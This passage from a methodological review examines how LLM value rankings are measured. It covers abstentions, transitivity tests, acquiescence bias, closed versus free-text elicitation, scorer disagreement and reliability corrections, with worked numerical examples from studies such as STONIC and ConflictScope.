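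According to Mahajan and colleagues, the figure rose to 0.7 because models that may abstain do so when their preferences are weak, and the remaining answers reflect priorities that also show up in the dilemmas. This is plausible, but the question wording may also have contributed. The forced-choice baseline reproduced an earlier study's protocol, in which the wording varied a lot between questions, whereas the researchers wrote five templates with more uniform wording for their own questions.

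The collapse in the last row is weak evidence about what the models value. Each model answered 240 ordered pairs of values under five templates, or 1,200 abstract questions, so a model that abstained on 99% of them would leave 12 answers for ranking 16 values. The researchers excluded models that abstained even more often from the comparison, but a ranking can be fragile at much lower abstention rates. They conclude that studies should model neutral answers instead of discarding them.

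### What discarding neutral answers does to a ranking

Suppose a model answers 100 scenarios for each of three value pairs and may abstain.

| Value pair | Chooses the first | Chooses the second | Abstains | First value's win rate, abstentions discarded | First value's win rate, abstentions counted as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy against safety | 9 | 1 | 90 | 90% | 54% |
| Privacy against honesty | 40 | 60 | 0 | 40% | 40% |
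| Safety against honesty | 55 | 45 | 0 | 55% | 55% |

If the researcher discards the abstentions and averages each value's two win rates, privacy comes first with 65%, ahead of honesty with 52.5% and safety with 32.5%. If each abstention counts as half a win for both sides, honesty comes first with 52.5%, then safety with 50.5% and privacy with 47%. Discarding the abstentions therefore moves privacy from last to first because of ten answers out of 300. Counting them as half wins may also be wrong, since "depends" need not mean an even split. Because the order changes with the counting rule, neither ranking is strong enough to report as the model's.

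Abstention can also make a model's values appear to differ between domains when they don't. For example, a model might have the same preferences in 100 medical scenarios and 100 matched workplace scenarios, but abstain in the medical ones whenever its preference is slight, perhaps because its training made it more cautious about medical advice.

| Preference, the same in both domains | Scenarios per domain | Answer at work | Answer in medicine |
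|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly for privacy | 20 | Privacy | Privacy |
| Slightly for privacy | 40 | Privacy | Depends |
| Slightly for safety | 10 | Safety | Depends |
| Strongly for safety | 30 | Safety | Safety |

The model chooses privacy in 60% of the workplace scenarios. In medicine, it chooses privacy in 20 of the 50 scenarios it answers, or 40%. The study would report that the model puts privacy first at work and safety first in medicine, although only its willingness to answer differs.

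Privacy's win rate in medicine would be 20% if the model had chosen safety in all 50 scenarios where it abstained, and 70% if it had chosen privacy in all of them. The workplace rate of 60% lies inside this range, so the answers do not establish that the model's priorities differ between the two domains. A study that allows abstention should report this range for each domain, together with the abstention rate. A large gap in abstention between medicine and the workplace is also worth reporting, because it shows when the model commits to an answer. Mahajan and colleagues' dilemmas cover nine domains, including healthcare and education, so the same calculation could be done for each of them.

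The position of the neutral option needs counterbalancing too. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) moved an "unknown" option through the three positions of a social-bias test. The model abstained on 92.6% of questions when "unknown" came first and on about 95.3% when it came later. These averages differ little, but the model switched between answering and abstaining on 7.8% of questions when only the position changed. In *Mind the Gap*, "equal" was always option C and "depends" was always option D.

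Some middle options offer a compromise instead of an abstention. In a pilot for *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025), models could choose a selfish, generous or "balanced" option, and every model chose "balanced" every time. The researchers switched to forced choice, with questions such as whether a friend with $100 should keep it all or donate it all. A compromise like donating half removes the conflict the scenario was meant to test, as would "persuade him to report himself" in the driver's case.

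### Whether a neutral answer means indifference

When Mazeika and colleagues forced GPT-4o to choose, its answers suggested that it values human lives differently depending on the country. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that this ranking of countries did not replicate when the model could say that it was indifferent. They argued that the forced choice had made trivial leanings look like an alarming hierarchy.

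Research on social bias suggests that a neutral answer does not always mean a model has no preference. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, asked models about people in isolation ("Should the school hire Mary?") and in direct comparison ("Who should be hired?", with Mary and James as the options). On one set of questions about favourable outcomes, Llama 3.1 70B showed almost no difference between women and men in isolation, but chose the woman nearly nine times in ten when it had to compare. Adding a neutral option to the comparison reduced the number of definite choices, but those that remained were still heavily skewed.

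The two studies disagree less than they seem to. GPT-4o may have had only slight leanings about countries, while the models in the hiring questions had leanings that a neutral answer hid. Changing the stakes, which can test for a position lock, can also distinguish these cases. A nearly indifferent model should start to choose when the stakes change. If a model answers "depends" no matter how likely another blackout is, it has probably declined to decide, and its abstentions don't show how it balances the two values.

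Marcuzzi and colleagues' result also matters for ratings, which judge each option in isolation. A model might rate both keeping the secret and reporting the blackouts as acceptable, yet choose the same one almost every time when asked to pick between them. In their study, the gap between the two formats disappeared when the text contained enough information to settle the answer, so the gap should matter most in the evenly balanced scenarios that researchers prefer for testing values.

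### Checking that the choices form a ranking

Values can always be ranked by win rate, but the ranking may not match the model's choices. If a model favours privacy over safety, safety over honesty, and honesty over privacy, no ranking is consistent with all three preferences. Choices without such cycles are called transitive.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* tested this for seven moral principles, including fairness, loyalty and care for people's physical well-being. For each of the 21 pairs of principles, models judged which of two violations was worse. Five models, six levels of severity and two option orders gave 60 complete sets of choices. The researchers read the probability of each answer directly from the model, with reasoning turned off.

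Let $P_{xy}$ be the probability that the model picks $x$ over $y$. The most lenient test takes every group of three principles and applies the rule

$$\text{if } P_{xy} \geq \tfrac{1}{2} \text{ and } P_{yz} \geq \tfrac{1}{2}, \text{ then } P_{xz} \geq \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Seven principles form 35 groups of three, and a failure in any one group rules out a ranking of all seven. Of the 60 sets, 36 passed. Only 8 passed a stricter test, which also required the model to follow one ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair.

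A model might also switch between several rankings, each of them transitive. Suppose it follows the orders privacy–safety–honesty, safety–honesty–privacy and honesty–privacy–safety a third of the time each. It then favours privacy over safety, safety over honesty and honesty over privacy, each with a probability of two thirds. This fails the lenient test although the model never contradicts itself within a ranking. To allow for such mixtures, the researchers used another test, which requires among other things that

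$$P_{xy} + P_{yz} - P_{xz} \leq 1$$

With seven principles, this condition is not enough, so they searched for a mixture of the 5,040 possible rankings that would reproduce the probabilities. They found one for only 13 of the 60 sets, so switching between rankings doesn't explain most of the failures.

The results looked much more consistent when the researchers averaged each model's 12 sets, with four of the five models passing both the lenient test and the mixture test. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the mixture test on its averages after failing it in all 12 sets. The averaged rankings of Gemini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast matched none of the rankings in their separate sets. The paper reports the same for GPT-5.2, but its detailed results include GPT-5.2's averaged ranking at one level of severity. Reversing the option order changed the ranking, or the cycles that prevented one, in 26 of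 30 cases. A study of domains should run the test within each domain as well as on the pooled data, because pooling medicine and the workplace could likewise produce a ranking that holds in neither.

A pass means more when a study compares more values. With three values, six of the eight possible patterns of choice are transitive, so a model that picks at random passes the lenient test 75% of the time. With seven values, only 0.24% of patterns are transitive. A model that always picks the first option can also pass. If a study prints every pair in alphabetical order, that model will produce a perfect alphabetical ranking, so researchers have to balance the option order before applying this test. A study with a single value pair has no ranking to check and can report the win rate.

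### Agreement and extreme answers in ratings

Ratings always produce a ranking, because numbers cannot form a cycle, so they may hide cycles in the model's choices. They also introduce biases of their own, such as agreement bias, the tendency to endorse a statement whatever it says. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate that this bias is around 10% in human surveys.

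Questionnaires guard against it with reversed items. For example, a test of neuroticism includes both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". An anxious person agrees with one and disagrees with the other, while someone who agrees with everything agrees with both. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, used this to separate traits from bias in 56 models. They gave the models a 300-item personality questionnaire and a set of 24 measures of risk-taking, which included choices between lotteries, and compared the results with 20,993 people on the questionnaire and 1,507 on the risk measures. Their equation for an answer is

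$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, $\theta_i$ is the trait of respondent $i$, $b_i$ is the respondent's bias, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. The sign $k_j$ is 1 for an ordinary item and −1 for a reversed one. If $\bar{R}_f$ is a respondent's average answer to ordinary items and $\bar{R}_r$ the average for reversed ones, then

$$\hat{\theta} = m + \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar{R}_f - \bar{R}_r), \qquad \hat{b} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar{R}_f + \bar{R}_r) - m$$

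The same arithmetic works for values. Suppose a model gives 4 out of 5 to "The doctor should keep the secret" and 4 to "The doctor should report the blackouts". The estimated preference is $3 + (4-4)/2 = 3$, the midpoint, and the bias is $(4+4)/2 - 3 = 1$. A researcher who asked only about keeping the secret would conclude that the model favours privacy.

People with high averages on ordinary items tended to have low averages on reversed items, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.82 for the five personality traits. In models the correlations were positive, from 0.61 to 0.81. Meyer and colleagues convert a correlation $\rho$ into the share of variation due to bias with the formula $(1+\rho)/2$, which gives 9% to 16% for people and 81% to 90% for models. The models' correlations stayed positive without the five models that gave the same number for every item.

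Bias also made poor measurements look reliable. Across the 29 instruments, the more reversed items an instrument had, the less consistent the models' answers were (a correlation of −0.95, compared with −0.41 in people). On instruments with few or no reversed items, their answers were consistent enough to be mistaken for evidence of a stable trait.

The 81% to 90% range describes differences between models, not the share of each answer that bias determines, and it does not directly measure how one model's answers differ between domains. The average bias was 0.51 on the risk instruments and 0.30 on personality, which is more relevant to domain effects because a bias that changes with the subject can create a false difference between subjects. Proprietary models had less bias than open ones (0.23 against 0.48), but still more than the average person (0.09).

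Some models leaned towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end, so a general tendency to agree does not explain the bias. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) found that plainly worded yes/no questions produced a lean towards "no" for every combination of model and language, though its size varied greatly between combinations.

A model may misread reversed items. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) compared models with human survey respondents and found that several models answered ordinary items much as people did but agreed too often with reversed ones. Meyer and colleagues checked for misreading by dropping reversed items that contained a negation, and their correlations barely changed. A researcher can avoid this problem by writing both statements without negations, as in the doctor's case.

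Meyer and colleagues' equation leaves out extreme responding, which is a preference for the ends of the scale. Models tend to avoid the ends. *Probable but Not Valid* found that people gave extreme answers 27% of the time and GPT-5.4 mini 2.4%, and that every model used the midpoint at least as often as people did. If a model rates nearly everything 3 or 4, many value pairs will end in ties. It would be worse if the model's response style differed between domains. Suppose a model rates privacy 5 and safety 1 in medicine, but 4 and 2 at work, only because it avoids the ends of the scale in workplace questions. Privacy's lead is four points in medicine and two at work, so subtracting one rating from the other does not remove the effect of response style. Such ratings can safely show only the order of the two values, which is the same in both domains.

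Changing the format does not always change the conclusion. In *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026), GPT-5.4 played 50 characters in 500 scenarios. It either chose one of three ways to handle an emotion or rated each from 1 to 5. The links between the characters' personalities and their strategies were largely the same in both formats. For example, more conscientious characters were less likely to show their real feelings. These results compare characters who all faced the same scenarios, so any effect of format that all the characters shared would have cancelled out.

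### A questionnaire set against concrete conflicts

Studies often change the format and the content together, which makes a shift in values hard to interpret. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models' answers to a standard questionnaire with their advice in dilemmas. In the questionnaire, each model rated from 1 to 6 how well 40 short portraits of people matched its own principles. In the dilemmas, it wrote open-ended advice, and GPT-4o rated from 1 to 6 how closely that advice resembled what a person holding each of the two conflicting values would say. The dilemmas came from 36 templates, with five versions of each.

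The researchers adjusted for each model's average score, then measured how far each value rose or fell relative to the others. Tradition rose by 0.78 points and benevolence by 0.64, and both rose in all ten models. Self-direction rose by 0.65. Conformity fell by 0.99, universalism (concern for all people and nature) by 0.53 and power by 0.38. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models express broad ideals in the abstract and more pragmatic priorities in real conflicts.

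The scorer is probably not the main cause of the shift. On the questionnaire, GPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.874 on average with the models' own, and on a sample of dilemmas it agreed with human raters about as well as they agreed with one another. The content is a more likely cause. Tradition and conformity faced the same three opponents in the dilemmas (self-direction, stimulation and hedonism), yet one rose and the other fell. This could be because the conformity portraits describe people who follow rules and are always polite, while the tradition portraits include someone devoutly religious. The prompt included an instruction to compare the portraits with the guidelines the models were trained to follow, which would favour the rule-follower over the believer. A dilemma about a family custom involves neither religious faith nor an assistant's guidelines.

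How much the format added is unknown, because no condition changed only the format. Researchers could find out by having the models rate both options in each dilemma from 1 to 6, and by having them discuss the portraits in free text for GPT-4o to score.

The study's pressure condition has the same problem. Models had to choose immediately between two options, could not compromise, and were warned that delay would be catastrophic. Security rose in all ten models, by 0.58 points on average, and hedonism fell in all ten. Milder and harsher versions of the prompt gave similar results for Qwen3-Max, but every version combined urgency with pressure to choose. A warning of catastrophe is itself a reason to favour security, so the forced choice may not have contributed to the rise. The study did not test a forced choice in the same dilemmas without an emergency.

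## Comparing closed answers with open-ended ones

People seldom ask a chatbot to choose between A and B. The van driver's doctor would describe the case and ask what to do, and the model would reply with a few paragraphs. Open-ended elicitation imitates this by giving the model a scenario without options and inferring its value priorities from what it writes. This removes the effects of option order, answer letters and rating scales. However, someone has to judge which value each text favours, and that judgement can be wrong.

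### From free text to a ranking

The researcher first presents the model with the same scenarios it answers in closed form, but asks a neutral, open-ended question such as "What should the doctor do, and why?" A person or another language model then codes which value each answer supports. Finally, the researcher combines the codes into win rates or average scores and ranks the values.

A scorer can code an open-ended answer by its decision or by the values its text expresses. Suppose the model writes three paragraphs on the importance of confidentiality and then concludes that the doctor must report the driver. Coding the decision counts the answer as favoring safety, while coding the text will probably give privacy the higher score. The decision is better evidence of value priority because it shows which value the model chose when the two conflicted, and researchers can compare it directly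 with a forced choice. Coding the text measures something closer to emphasis, but it can cover many values at once.

Choosing the value pair in advance makes the scorer's task easier. Zhang and colleagues built their dilemmas from 12 pairs of opposed values, so their scorer had to rate only two values per answer instead of searching for all ten.

Scorer error matters most when it differs between domains. Suppose a model sides with privacy in 60 of 100 medical scenarios and 60 of 100 workplace scenarios. The scorer codes every workplace answer correctly. In medicine, many answers that keep the driver's secret also urge him to see a specialist, and the scorer miscodes a quarter of the privacy answers as safety. The measured win rate for privacy is then 60% in the workplace and 45% in medicine, although the model's priorities are the same in both.

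Errors can also arise before scoring. *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities* (Liu, Ghate and colleagues) presents ConflictScope, a program that generates scenarios in which two values conflict. In one, a 74-year-old nursing home resident with advanced pancreatic cancer believes that her condition is treatable. A language model writes a message from a user in the scenario, and ConflictScope ranks the tested model's values based on its replies. These replies supported protective values such as harmlessness less, and personal values such as user autonomy more, than multiple-choice answers did. A team that used multiple choice in one domain and free text in another could mistake this shift for a domain effect.

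*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) reused ConflictScope and found that the simulated users often referred to things that were missing, such as a student's essay. If a model only asks to see the essay, its response doesn't show which value it prioritizes, but a scorer that must name a value will still record one.

### Stances agree more than rankings

Earlier studies disagree about how much the format matters. *ValueBench* (2024) gives an example in which a model's rating of a statement conflicts with its answer to a user's question about the same value. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, cites three studies to support its conclusion that questionnaire results often differ from the values models express in open-ended conversations.

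Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, found more agreement. They used GPT-4 to generate about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, such as whether euthanasia is morally acceptable, and removed questions that were too vague. Models answered each question by multiple choice and wrote a paragraph of arguments about it. Llama 3 classified each paragraph by the answer it leaned towards. Large models were relatively consistent between the two formats, though somewhat less consistent across related questions when they answered in free text. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o classified the paragraphs much as Llama 3 did, with a median agreement of about 0.7 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

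Value rankings could still change greatly between formats despite this result, because Moore and colleagues compared only stances. For example, a model can support euthanasia in both formats but appeal to autonomy in one and compassion in the other. The questions also included easy topics such as Thanksgiving and national parks, on which models were more consistent than on controversial ones. Agreement is likely to be lower in studies of value conflicts, which use mostly hard cases.

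### Ratings, choices and free answers in STONIC

*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) compared three formats on the same 5,144 situations, drawn from four existing collections: 3,000 dilemmas about AI, 1,360 everyday dilemmas, 680 short moral choices and 104 longer social situations. Each situation came with two written options, except the longer social situations, which came with five. The study tested 35 configurations, each a particular open model with fixed settings, of which 20 were assistants and 15 were base models.

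The models rated every option separately on a six-point scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". They also chose between options in pairs, with each pair shown in both orders. Finally, without seeing the options, they wrote a short answer about what to do and why. Each configuration received 27,944 prompts, including a 40-item values questionnaire.

A scorer then labelled the written options and the free answers with ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as security, benevolence and self-direction. A model's three value profiles came from the options it rated highly, the options it picked and its free answers. Seventeen configurations had enough data for all three profiles, and the table shows how similar the rankings of the ten values were between each pair of formats. The ranges also include a few configurations with data for only some of the formats.

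| Formats compared | Median rank correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings and choices | 0.73 | −0.38 to 0.95 |
| Ratings and free answers | 0.43 | −0.48 to 0.66 |
| Choices and free answers | 0.50 | 0.13 to 0.70 |

The two closed formats agree with each other more than either agrees with free text, but the design probably exaggerates this. Ratings and choices use the same written options, so if the scorer mislabels an option, the mistake enters both profiles and makes them look more alike. Free answers are new text, so they don't share those mistakes. The question also changed with the format, and even a consistent person could answer the three versions differently. The rating prompt asked how similar a response was to the model's own thoughts, the choice prompt asked what the model would do or endorse, and the free-text prompt asked what should be done.

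Averaged over models, self-direction ranked first in forced choices but fifth in free answers, while achievement ranked ninth in choices and fourth in free answers. Part of the reason is that a free-text score combines how often a value comes up with how favourably the text treats it, whereas a forced choice presents a value whether or not the model would have mentioned it. The scorer found universalism in only 4.5% of free answers, and it ranked ninth there even though those answers nearly always treated it favourably. Self-direction appeared in 28.5% of free answers and ranked higher, despite much more mixed treatment.

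Two results in *STONIC* do not require a scorer. In the ten configurations that passed every check, models typically chose the option they had rated higher about 73% of the time, counting ties as half. The researchers also had models choose between their own earlier free answer and the written options. They scored each comparison 1 if the model picked its own answer in both orders, −1 if it picked the written option in both, and 0 if it switched. In all 17 configurations with enough data, the model chose its own answer more often than the written options, with a median score of 0.79. This suggests that what models write is somewhat consistent with what they choose, but a model may also pick its own answer because it is more detailed or in a familiar style.

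Option position affected choices in all 18 configurations that had enough data to test it. Ten leaned towards the first option and eight towards the second. Llama 3 8B picked the first option 39% of the time and Ministral 8B 66%. Chetvergov and colleagues built the choice profiles only from pairs where the model picked the same option in both orders. That removes many close cases, much as discarding abstentions does, and could itself make the choice ranking differ from the free-text ranking.

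In one example, GLM-4.7-Flash gave a very different answer in each format. It gave its highest rating to advice about personal growth and building a support network. When it had to choose between options, a different one won all eight of its comparisons. In its free answer, it recommended consulting a divorce lawyer, making a plan and gathering resources. An average of the three value profiles would describe none of these answers well.

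### Five scorers for the same answers

Chetvergov and colleagues ran five automatic scorers on the free answers. The table uses the scorer that reads the text sentence by sentence as a reference point and compares its top value with each of the others'. The reference scorer isn't necessarily the most accurate.

| Scorer | Answers in which it found any value | Same top value as the reference |
|---|---|---|
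| Main scorer: extracts statements about values, then judges support or opposition | 53% | 31% |
| Uses the same statements, but judges only whether a value is present | 96% | 59% |
| Reads the text sentence by sentence and judges presence | 97% | (reference) |
| Reads the whole text at once and judges presence | 97% | 82% |
| FULCRA: predicts a score for each of the ten values from the whole text | 97% | 32% |

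The choice of scorer can greatly change the ranking. The main scorer ranked universalism second from last, while the second scorer ranked it first, although both used the same extracted statements. The main scorer ranked achievement fourth, but all three scorers that judge whether a value is present put it in the bottom two. Achievement's higher rank in free answers than in choices may therefore be due more to the scorer than to the models.

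Some disagreement between scorers is legitimate. A text can mention power in order to reject it, so a scorer that checks whether a value is mentioned should give a different result from one that checks whether the text supports it. Other disagreements look like errors. The researchers examined eight answers in which the main scorer found no value and another scorer found a strong one, and all eight contained an explicit statement about a value.

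Human annotators disagreed too. Three of them labelled 200 free answers, and their agreement on whether a value was present was 0.415, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers then tested how well three of the scorers separated the values that most annotators saw from those they didn't, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. FULCRA scored 0.893, but only on the 91 answers for which it had results. On all 200, the second scorer in the table reached 0.784 and the main scorer 0.585. The main scorer was not built to detect whether a value is present, but all three correlations between formats depend on its scores.

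*STONIC* does not claim that a model's ratings, choices and free answers share one value profile. The researchers had decided in advance to make this claim only if at least 80% of the data in every bank had valid value scores. No configuration met this requirement, largely because the main scorer found no value in 47% of free answers. The estimates were still mildly encouraging, because in all 18 configurations with enough data, a model's ratings and free answers were more alike for the same situation than for two situations paired at random. The evidence was insufficient to claim a shared profile, but this does not mean that the profiles are unrelated.

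The free-text rankings also differed between banks. Security ranked first in the dilemmas about AI, conformity in the everyday dilemmas, and benevolence in the social situations. These differences may reflect domain, but they could also come from the particular scenarios in each bank or from the scorer, since nobody knows whether it is equally accurate across banks.

### Short answers against long ones

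In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) tested whether the length of an answer affects the values it expresses. They used five small models (Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2 7B and OLMo 7B), each before and after training as an assistant.

For the short answers, each model chose one of two actions in 1,360 everyday dilemmas. The dataset lists the values behind each action, from a set of 301. Several values usually support the same action, so a choice doesn't show which of them mattered. Nair and Wang dealt with this using TrueSkill, a rating system for team games. They treated each action as a team of values and raised a value's rating when the model chose its action, so a value that was repeatedly chosen alongside different values gained a higher rating.

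For the long answers, each model wrote exactly 5, 10 or 20 arguments, beginning with those that reflected the values it found most appropriate. GPT-4o extracted the arguments and picked five values for each. A value's score depends on how early it first appears:

$$w_v = -\,\text{average}\left(\frac{\text{position of the first argument that expresses } v}{\text{number of arguments}}\right)$$

If privacy first appears in the second of ten arguments in one answer and in the fourth of ten in another, its score is −0.3. Higher scores mean earlier appearances.

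Short-answer scores correlated weakly with long-answer scores, whether the long answers contained 5, 10 or 20 arguments. Training as an assistant modestly strengthened this correlation. Rankings from long answers also correlated weakly with one another when the number of arguments changed, although the rankings from 10 and 20 arguments agreed better with each other than either did with the ranking from 5. A difference between closed and open formats cannot explain this second result, since all of these answers were long.

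The scoring method probably contributes to the instability. The average covers only the answers in which a value appears, so a value that comes up in three of 1,360 answers, always in the first argument, would get the highest possible score, ahead of a value that usually comes second but appears in nearly every answer. Short and long answers were also scored differently, so their correlation would probably be below 1 even if the preferences were the same. The long prompt also told the model to order its arguments by its own value preferences, while the short prompt asked only for an action.

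Nair and Wang also collected long answers to 63 survey questions on topics such as crime, health and automation. Rankings from answers of different lengths usually agreed less on these questions than on the everyday dilemmas. Free-text rankings may therefore be more stable in some domains than others, which could make two domains look different even if the model's priorities are the same in both.

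### Questionnaires against likely replies

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, avoided scoring free text because such scoring introduces errors. They took 104 real questions and requests, each with five prepared replies, and measured how likely each model was to produce each reply. The same collection is the smallest bank in *STONIC*. Earlier researchers had linked the replies to values by asking 681 people how closely each reply matched their own thinking. If people who cared about security identified with a reply, the reply counted towards security.

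This method lies between closed and open-ended elicitation, because the model neither sees a list of options nor writes freely. The prepared replies were reasonably realistic. When Song and colleagues mixed the five replies with ten that the model had written, the most likely prepared reply typically ranked fourth of the 15. *GYROval* also describes a comparison of ten models in which a probability-based method was the most robust way to score survey answers, although every method had problems.

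Eight open models with 4 to 235 billion parameters also completed a 40-item and a 21-item values questionnaire. The rankings from the two questionnaires had an average correlation of 0.74. The ranking from likely replies correlated at only 0.31 with the longer questionnaire and 0.28 with the shorter one. The correlation with the longer questionnaire was 0.72 for Qwen 2.5 72B but −0.08 for Qwen 3 30B. In every model, power ranked higher and hedonism lower in the replies than in the longer questionnaire, but most other values ranked higher in some models and lower in others. *STONIC* found an even weaker relationship between the 40-item questionnaire and free answers, with a median correlation of 0.04 across 14 configurations.

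Song and colleagues think models partly recognise what a questionnaire is testing. When asked which value or trait an item measures, models had average scores between 0.69 and 0.83 out of 1 on questionnaire items, but scored 0.09 on the prepared replies. A model that recognises a question about benevolence can give the answer its training favours, and that answer may be of little use for predicting how it replies to an ordinary request.

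To test this, the researchers rewrote the items to make their purpose less obvious. For example, "is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". On a personality questionnaire, the share of variation in answers explained by the trait being measured fell from 49% to 24%. On the values questionnaire, it fell only from 53% to 43%, a drop that was not statistically significant. Rewriting also brought questionnaire rankings closer to those from likely replies. Recognition therefore seems to explain part of the gap, but the evidence is stronger for personality than for values.

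A low correlation can also mean that one of the measures is mostly noise. The value associated with each prepared reply explained only about 4% of the variation in the probability that models assigned to it, which is what random labels would produce. When people rated the same replies, values explained 8% of the variation, compared with 2% for random labels. The replies carry some information about values, but the models' probabilities barely reflect it. A ranking based on such noisy scores could hardly correlate strongly with any other measure, though Song and colleagues take the result as a sign that models lack the stable dispositions that questionnaires suggest.

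### Other reasons for formats to disagree

A model's priorities may really depend on the format, but researchers should first rule out simpler explanations, such as scorer error or the model noticing that it is being tested. The written options can also introduce considerations that the model wouldn't have raised. For example, a model that answers freely may never mention the driver's three months without pay, while the option "Keep the driver's secret" makes his interests hard to overlook. Researchers can test this by showing the model both options but still letting it answer freely. If the results move towards those of the forced choice, the options account for at least part of the gap.

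Free answers also contain hedges. In Nair and Wang's study, Qwen2 7B's argument for avoiding conflict with a friend included the caveat that this approach did not fully fit respect and trust, the values favoured in its short answers. A scorer that lists the values in this argument could code it as favouring either side. Asking the model to finish with one recommendation makes the decision easier to code. Answers that still recommend nothing need a separate code, like the abstentions Mahajan and colleagues studied.

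Researchers can check the scorer by giving it texts whose decision is already known. They can have a model write some answers that keep the driver's secret and others that report him, half of them with a long discussion of the opposing value, and measure how often the scorer gets the decision right. The check should include equal numbers of texts from each domain, because a scorer that is right 90% of the time overall could be right on 98% of workplace texts and 82% of medical ones.

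If a gap between formats remains after these checks, the model may be applying different priorities in each format. The shift from harmlessness towards autonomy in *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities* could be an example. A model may give more weight to a user's wishes when a user is actually asking for help. If so, open-ended results better predict how the model will behave in conversation.

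### How much unreliability can explain

Two measures of the same thing will not correlate perfectly if either contains random error. Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that is not random error. Charles Spearman, who also devised the rank correlation, published a formula in 1904 that links it to the observed correlation:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1 R_2}$$

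Here $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the reliabilities of the two measures, and $r_{\text{true}}$ is the correlation they would have without random error. Suppose a ranking from choices has a reliability of 0.7 and one from free answers has a reliability of 0.6. Even if both measure exactly the same priorities, their correlation will be at most about

$$\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.6} \approx 0.65$$

An observed correlation of 0.50 would then correspond to a true correlation of $0.50/0.65 \approx 0.77$. The formats would still differ, but much less than one would infer from the observed 0.50.

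*STONIC* does not report the reliability of each format, so these figures are only illustrative. The table adds an assumed reliability of 0.8 for ratings and applies the formula to all three median correlations.

| Formats compared | Assumed reliabilities | Highest possible correlation | Observed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings and choices | 0.8 and 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Ratings and free answers | 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
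| Choices and free answers | 0.7 and 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

On these assumptions, unreliability could explain nearly all of the disagreement between ratings and choices, but not the disagreement between closed and free answers. If free answers were less reliable than assumed, unreliability could explain that disagreement too. With a reliability of 0.36, the corrected correlation between choices and free answers would be almost exactly 1.

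A researcher can estimate reliability by splitting the scenarios at random into two halves, scoring the values separately in each half and correlating the results. Each half has only half the scenarios, so the correlation $r$ between them understates the reliability of the full set, which is approximately

$$R = \frac{2r}{1+r}$$

Halves that correlate at 0.43 give a reliability of 0.60. Averaging the estimate over many random splits, separately for each format and domain, is better. Running the same prompts again is not a substitute, because it leaves out the variation between scenarios.

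To measure one part of reliability, Nair and Wang sampled ten long answers to each question and compared the rankings from each set of answers. OLMo's rankings changed a lot between sets, which they suggest may explain why its short and long answers agreed so poorly.

The correction assumes that the errors in the two measures are independent, but in *STONIC* ratings and choices share any mistakes in the labels of the written options. That raises their observed correlation and makes 0.98 too high. The correction also counts a scorer's consistent bias as part of the true score, because a scorer that always misses universalism will miss it in both halves. When reliability is close to zero, as it may be for the likely replies in Song and colleagues' study, the formula divides by a number near zero and the result is meaningless.

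Each model's correlation is also imprecise because it is calculated from only ten values. An observed correlation of 0.50 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.9. The median across many models is more informative, though all the models answered the same situations and had the same scorer.

### When noise reverses the majority

Besides weakening a correlation, noise can make one format favour privacy and another favour safety, even if the model's preferences never change. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) study the same problem in people in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*. Economists measure attitudes to risk by asking people to choose between a sure payment and a lottery, or to name the sure payment they value as much as the lottery. People usually look more cautious when choosing than when naming a payment, and many researchers have concluded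 from this that people have no stable preferences.

O'Donoghue and colleagues assume instead that each person has a fixed value $y^*$ for the lottery, and that random noise affects both choices and valuations. The probability that a person favours a sure payment $y$ is then

$$P_{\text{choice}} = F_c(y - y^*), \qquad P_{\text{valuation}} = F_v(y - y^*)$$

where $F_c$ and $F_v$ describe the noise in the two formats. If the noise is symmetric, the same person favours the same side at least half the time in both formats. But the two probabilities can differ, and the noisier format gives the one closer to 50%. Across a group of people with different preferences, the majority can even reverse.

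The same can happen across a set of scenarios. Suppose a model strongly favours privacy in 40 scenarios and slightly favours safety in 60, and that one format has almost no noise while the other has a lot.

| Scenarios | Privacy answers, little noise | Privacy answers, much noise |
|---|---|---|
| 40 with a strong preference for privacy | 100% | 95% |
| 60 with a slight preference for safety | 0% | 40% |
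| All 100 | 40% | 62% |

The noise hardly affects the strong preferences but often reverses the slight ones. Safety therefore wins overall in one format and privacy in the other, although the model's leaning in each scenario is the same in both formats. If free text were the noisier format and medicine had more of these slight preferences than the workplace, switching from forced choice to free text would raise privacy's win rate more in medicine, again without any change in priorities.

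O'Donoghue and colleagues applied their model to 323 earlier experiments and 424 newer ones. People looked more cautious in choices than in valuations in 70% to 80% of these experiments. But even under their strictest assumptions about noise, O'Donoghue and colleagues could statistically rule out stable preferences in only 20% of the earlier experiments and 12% of the newer ones.

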